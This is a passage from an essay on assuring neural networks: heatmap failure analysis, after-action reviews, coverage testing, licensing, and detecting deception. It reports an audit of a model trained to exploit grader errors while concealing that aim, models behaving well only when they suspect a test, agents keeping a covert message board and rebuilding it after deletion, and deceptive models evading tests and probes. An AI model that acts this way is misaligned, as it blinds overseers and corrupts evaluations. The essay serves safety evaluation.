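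A catch rate like this is only useful if false alarms are rare, because drivers will start to ignore a warning they hear every few minutes. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also notes that computing heatmaps while driving takes a noticeable amount of processing. It compares ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which doesn't use the driving network's internals. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct ordinary road pictures and warns when a reconstruction is poor. Neither method identifies why the car might fail, but they respond to different things. SelfOracle would probably react to thick fog whatever the driving network did, whereas ThirdEye would react if the fog changed where the network's attention went.

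Heatmaps can help to sort failures once testing has found them. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which collects the test pictures that a network got wrong and computes a heatmap for each. HUDD works backwards from the output, like Gerasimou and colleagues' method for finding important neurons, and can also make heatmaps for internal layers. It then groups pictures with similar heatmaps. Engineers look at a few pictures from each group and try to work out the common cause, such as a face turned too far to one side for the network to find the eyes.

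The program then uses the groups to choose pictures for retraining. It searches a large unlabelled set for pictures whose heatmaps are close to one of the groups, so people label only those likely to cause the same errors. *HUDD* (2022) notes that engineers can also show this process to regulators, since methods that reduce the unsafe portion of the input space are valued under ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for road vehicle safety.

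Comparing heatmaps takes a lot of computation, because 500 failures make 124,750 pairs and each comparison may involve thousands of neurons. A later paper from the same group, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), instead groups the failures by features that a ready-made image network extracts from the pictures, without looking inside the network under test. Heatmaps have the advantage of grouping pictures by what influenced the wrong answer, so two pictures of albatrosses that look quite different could end up together because the network relied on the water in both.

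However, HUDD can only sort failures that somebody has already found. The car stopped in all 100 fog runs, so none of those runs would be in the collection of failures.

### Testers with tools

*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) describes an interface that testers at Oregon State University used to look for undiscovered faults in an AI agent. The agent plays Tug of War, a simplified strategy game in which two players try to destroy each other's bases. Testers watched replays and could stop at any moment to see which actions the agent had considered, what it predicted would follow from each, and what eventually happened. If the agent predicted that a damaged base would be repaired, for example, the tester had found a bug, because the game doesn't allow repairs.

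Such bugs can stay hidden in ordinary play. In an earlier case study, *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), AI experts found errors in the agent's reasoning that did not necessarily show in the action it chose. The errors tended to have short, general descriptions, which the experts could use to search for similar errors. The fog runs contain this sort of fault, where a system takes the right action for the wrong reason.

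When testers explored the agent however they liked, some did much better than others, so the researchers added the after-action review, which greatly increased the number of bugs found. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, explains that the review is meant to help people locate an agent's faults, because an overall pass mark doesn't show when they can rely on it. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), participants said that the procedure helped them think logically about the agent, and they were able to prove some of its predictions wrong.

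The improvement came from adding a procedure to tools the testers already had. This is good evidence for working systematically, but it does not show how many bugs the same people would have found by watching the games without explanations. The agent was also unusually easy to inspect because it planned by comparing predicted outcomes, which the interface displayed. A network that converts camera images directly into steering has no such predictions to display.

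One of the Oregon State researchers' explanation methods revealed that a network for recognising COVID-19 in chest x-rays was relying partly on a large letter "R", which marks the right side of the picture. Anyone who already suspected the letter could have covered it up and tested the network without looking inside it, but people came to suspect it because of the explanation.

### Audits for hidden aims

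An auditor may have to find behaviour that a language model has learned during training to conceal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged such an audit as a game. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data all discovered the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

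This may be the best-known result in favour of access to internals, but the game didn't test internals separately from other methods. The successful teams also used behavioural tests and searched the training data, which included texts about the grading errors. The game had only four teams, and none had the data without the internals, which would have been the informative comparison.

Anthropic has since used verbalisers in audits of its own models, for instance to estimate how often a model suspects that it is being tested. This is a sensible use, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will still pass, so passing is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. But the readings contain false claims and were no help in predicting which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Auditors can use them to decide what to try next, then run the model to check.

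### Coverage imposed from outside

Hollander mostly does not use internals in his recent work. He thinks the worst faults in AI-based vehicles are often specification bugs, where the requirements fail to express what people want. His example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot could be dangerous by doing nothing. Full knowledge of the robot's internals would not have helped, since it may have been doing what its designers intended.

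His remedy is to mix many risk factors at random and keep extending the list. A network that does all the driving no longer has modules to test separately, so engineers divide up the situations instead. In a 2026 post for Foretellix, he describes this as projecting modularity onto a system that has none, and suggests doing the same for language models. The factors might be what tempts the model to misbehave and which role it has. He crosses two factors at a time, lets everything else vary at random, and gives these figures as an illustration:

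| Role of the model | What tempts it | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
| Assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| Researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

Coverage here is the number of runs as a share of the number planned. If the plan was 1,000 runs per bucket, the first row, which seems the safest, had about one failure in 230 runs. Its true failure rate could still be over 2%, so the chief executive may be worse than the assistant. Hollander calls the proposal an argument by analogy rather than a result.

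In a later 2026 post for Foretellix, Hollander applies it to that summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board since May. The company wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hollander proposes going back to the last version of the model known to be good, trying a fix and testing again. He recognises that laboratories already retrain and retest. He would add the map, where every failure leads to new buckets and checks, and anything unchecked stays listed as a remaining risk.

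NIST, the US standards agency, starts from the same difficulty, that the structural coverage used for aviation software doesn't apply to neural networks. It measures combinations of input values instead. With three yes-or-no factors there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Fog | Night | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
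| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

The reduction in tests grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with four values each have over a million combinations but only 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

In the fog example, test 4 has fog and no pedestrian. If the car brakes for a large grey area, it will brake there too, and a simple check for needless stops will catch the fault without anyone reading an activation. A modest list of situations would therefore have exposed the fault that the crossing with "person ahead" was supposed to reveal. But the four tests never put a pedestrian in fog at night, and they don't cover thinner fog unless somebody adds it to the list. Reading the network's internal state would still help to show where the list is too short.

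NIST calls explainability a necessary but not sufficient condition for assurance. Its prototype explains a decision by finding combinations of input features that are common in a class and rare outside it. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so even if NIST is right that assurance requires explanations, they need not involve those internals.

### Licences instead of explanations

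Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that AI can be approved for use without an explanation of its mechanism. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to revoke a licence. The paper calls for the same safeguards for AI, with permission given for one particular use rather than for a model in general.

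They would judge each use on six conditions, including whether someone independent can check the outputs, whether anyone monitors the system after release, and whether affected people can appeal. Each condition scores $v_i = 1$ if it is met and 0 if not, and the result is the lowest score:

$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min_i v_i$$

A system that meets five of the six has an average of 0.83 but a result of 0, and does not get permission. This usefully prevents a high average from hiding a serious gap. But the score depends little on how thoroughly anyone has tested the system. For example, "domain coverage" is roughly the share of real use that falls within the permitted domain, so a car licensed for all weather could get the full score without ever being tested in fog.

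One of their arguments rests on a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal representations and how well its outputs dealt with them. They rightly conclude that understanding a model does not by itself correct it. The gap is also a reason to monitor internals, because a probe could flag a hazard that the output ignores.

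In another context, the paper cites evidence that language models can recognise letters and still fail to count them reliably. This weakens the comparison with surgeons, since exams work for people partly because someone who can do the hard things can usually do the easy ones. If that isn't true of a network, passing a test is weaker evidence about situations outside the test, and engineers have more reason to inspect the network's internals. Konrad and colleagues respond by keeping each permission narrow, which helps, although driving is not a narrow task.

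Their alternative also isn't in place yet. They cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US contained a prospective study of the device's performance after release. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) likewise want regulators to rely more on validating outputs where explanations are impracticable, but they add that this must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque when explaining them would be affordable.

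### Deception

Outside testing looks weakest against deception, because a model that is trying to deceive its testers can produce whatever they hope to see. Faking its internal states should be much harder. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the Gemini probes, used to think that this made interpretability the way to reliable safeguards. He now argues that it won't reliably find deception, because its tools have problems as serious as those of outside tests. The tools miss features and leave part of the computation unexplained, and researchers have no record of what a model is really "thinking" to check the results against. Above all, finding no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none, and nobody can say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. A capable model might also learn to make its internals unreadable to the tools.

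Defenders of internals can reply that outside tests are getting worse at this job. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test conversations from real ones with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and people scored 0.92. Hollander's method does not solve this problem either. Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025) describes strategic deception as unsolved, and his 2026 posts compare a model that is already working against its testers to a security problem. An adversary looks for the worst case, so a low average failure rate provides little assurance.

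A second reply is that an unreliable safeguard can still be worth having. If outside tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 50%, the two together miss 10%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Nanda agrees and recommends probes as a first layer of defence that takes little compute. The value of a clean result remains in dispute. An alarm from a probe gives people something to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is much harder to interpret, especially because developers have to train probes on deception they have staged or recognised, and the deception they most need to find is the kind they have so far missed.

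### What certification asks for

Regulators have so far treated explanations as one kind of evidence among several. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance on machine learning that distinguishes between explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to understand how a system came to behave as it did, and explanations that help pilots and other users during operation. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles from the same year, calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Neither document sets a percentage of neurons or features that tests must cover, whereas DO-178C does so for the statements and decisions in ordinary aircraft software. A carmaker could include combinations of scenarios and the "person ahead" readout in its safety argument, but it would have to persuade the assessor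 that the readout is right and that the listed states are the ones that matter.
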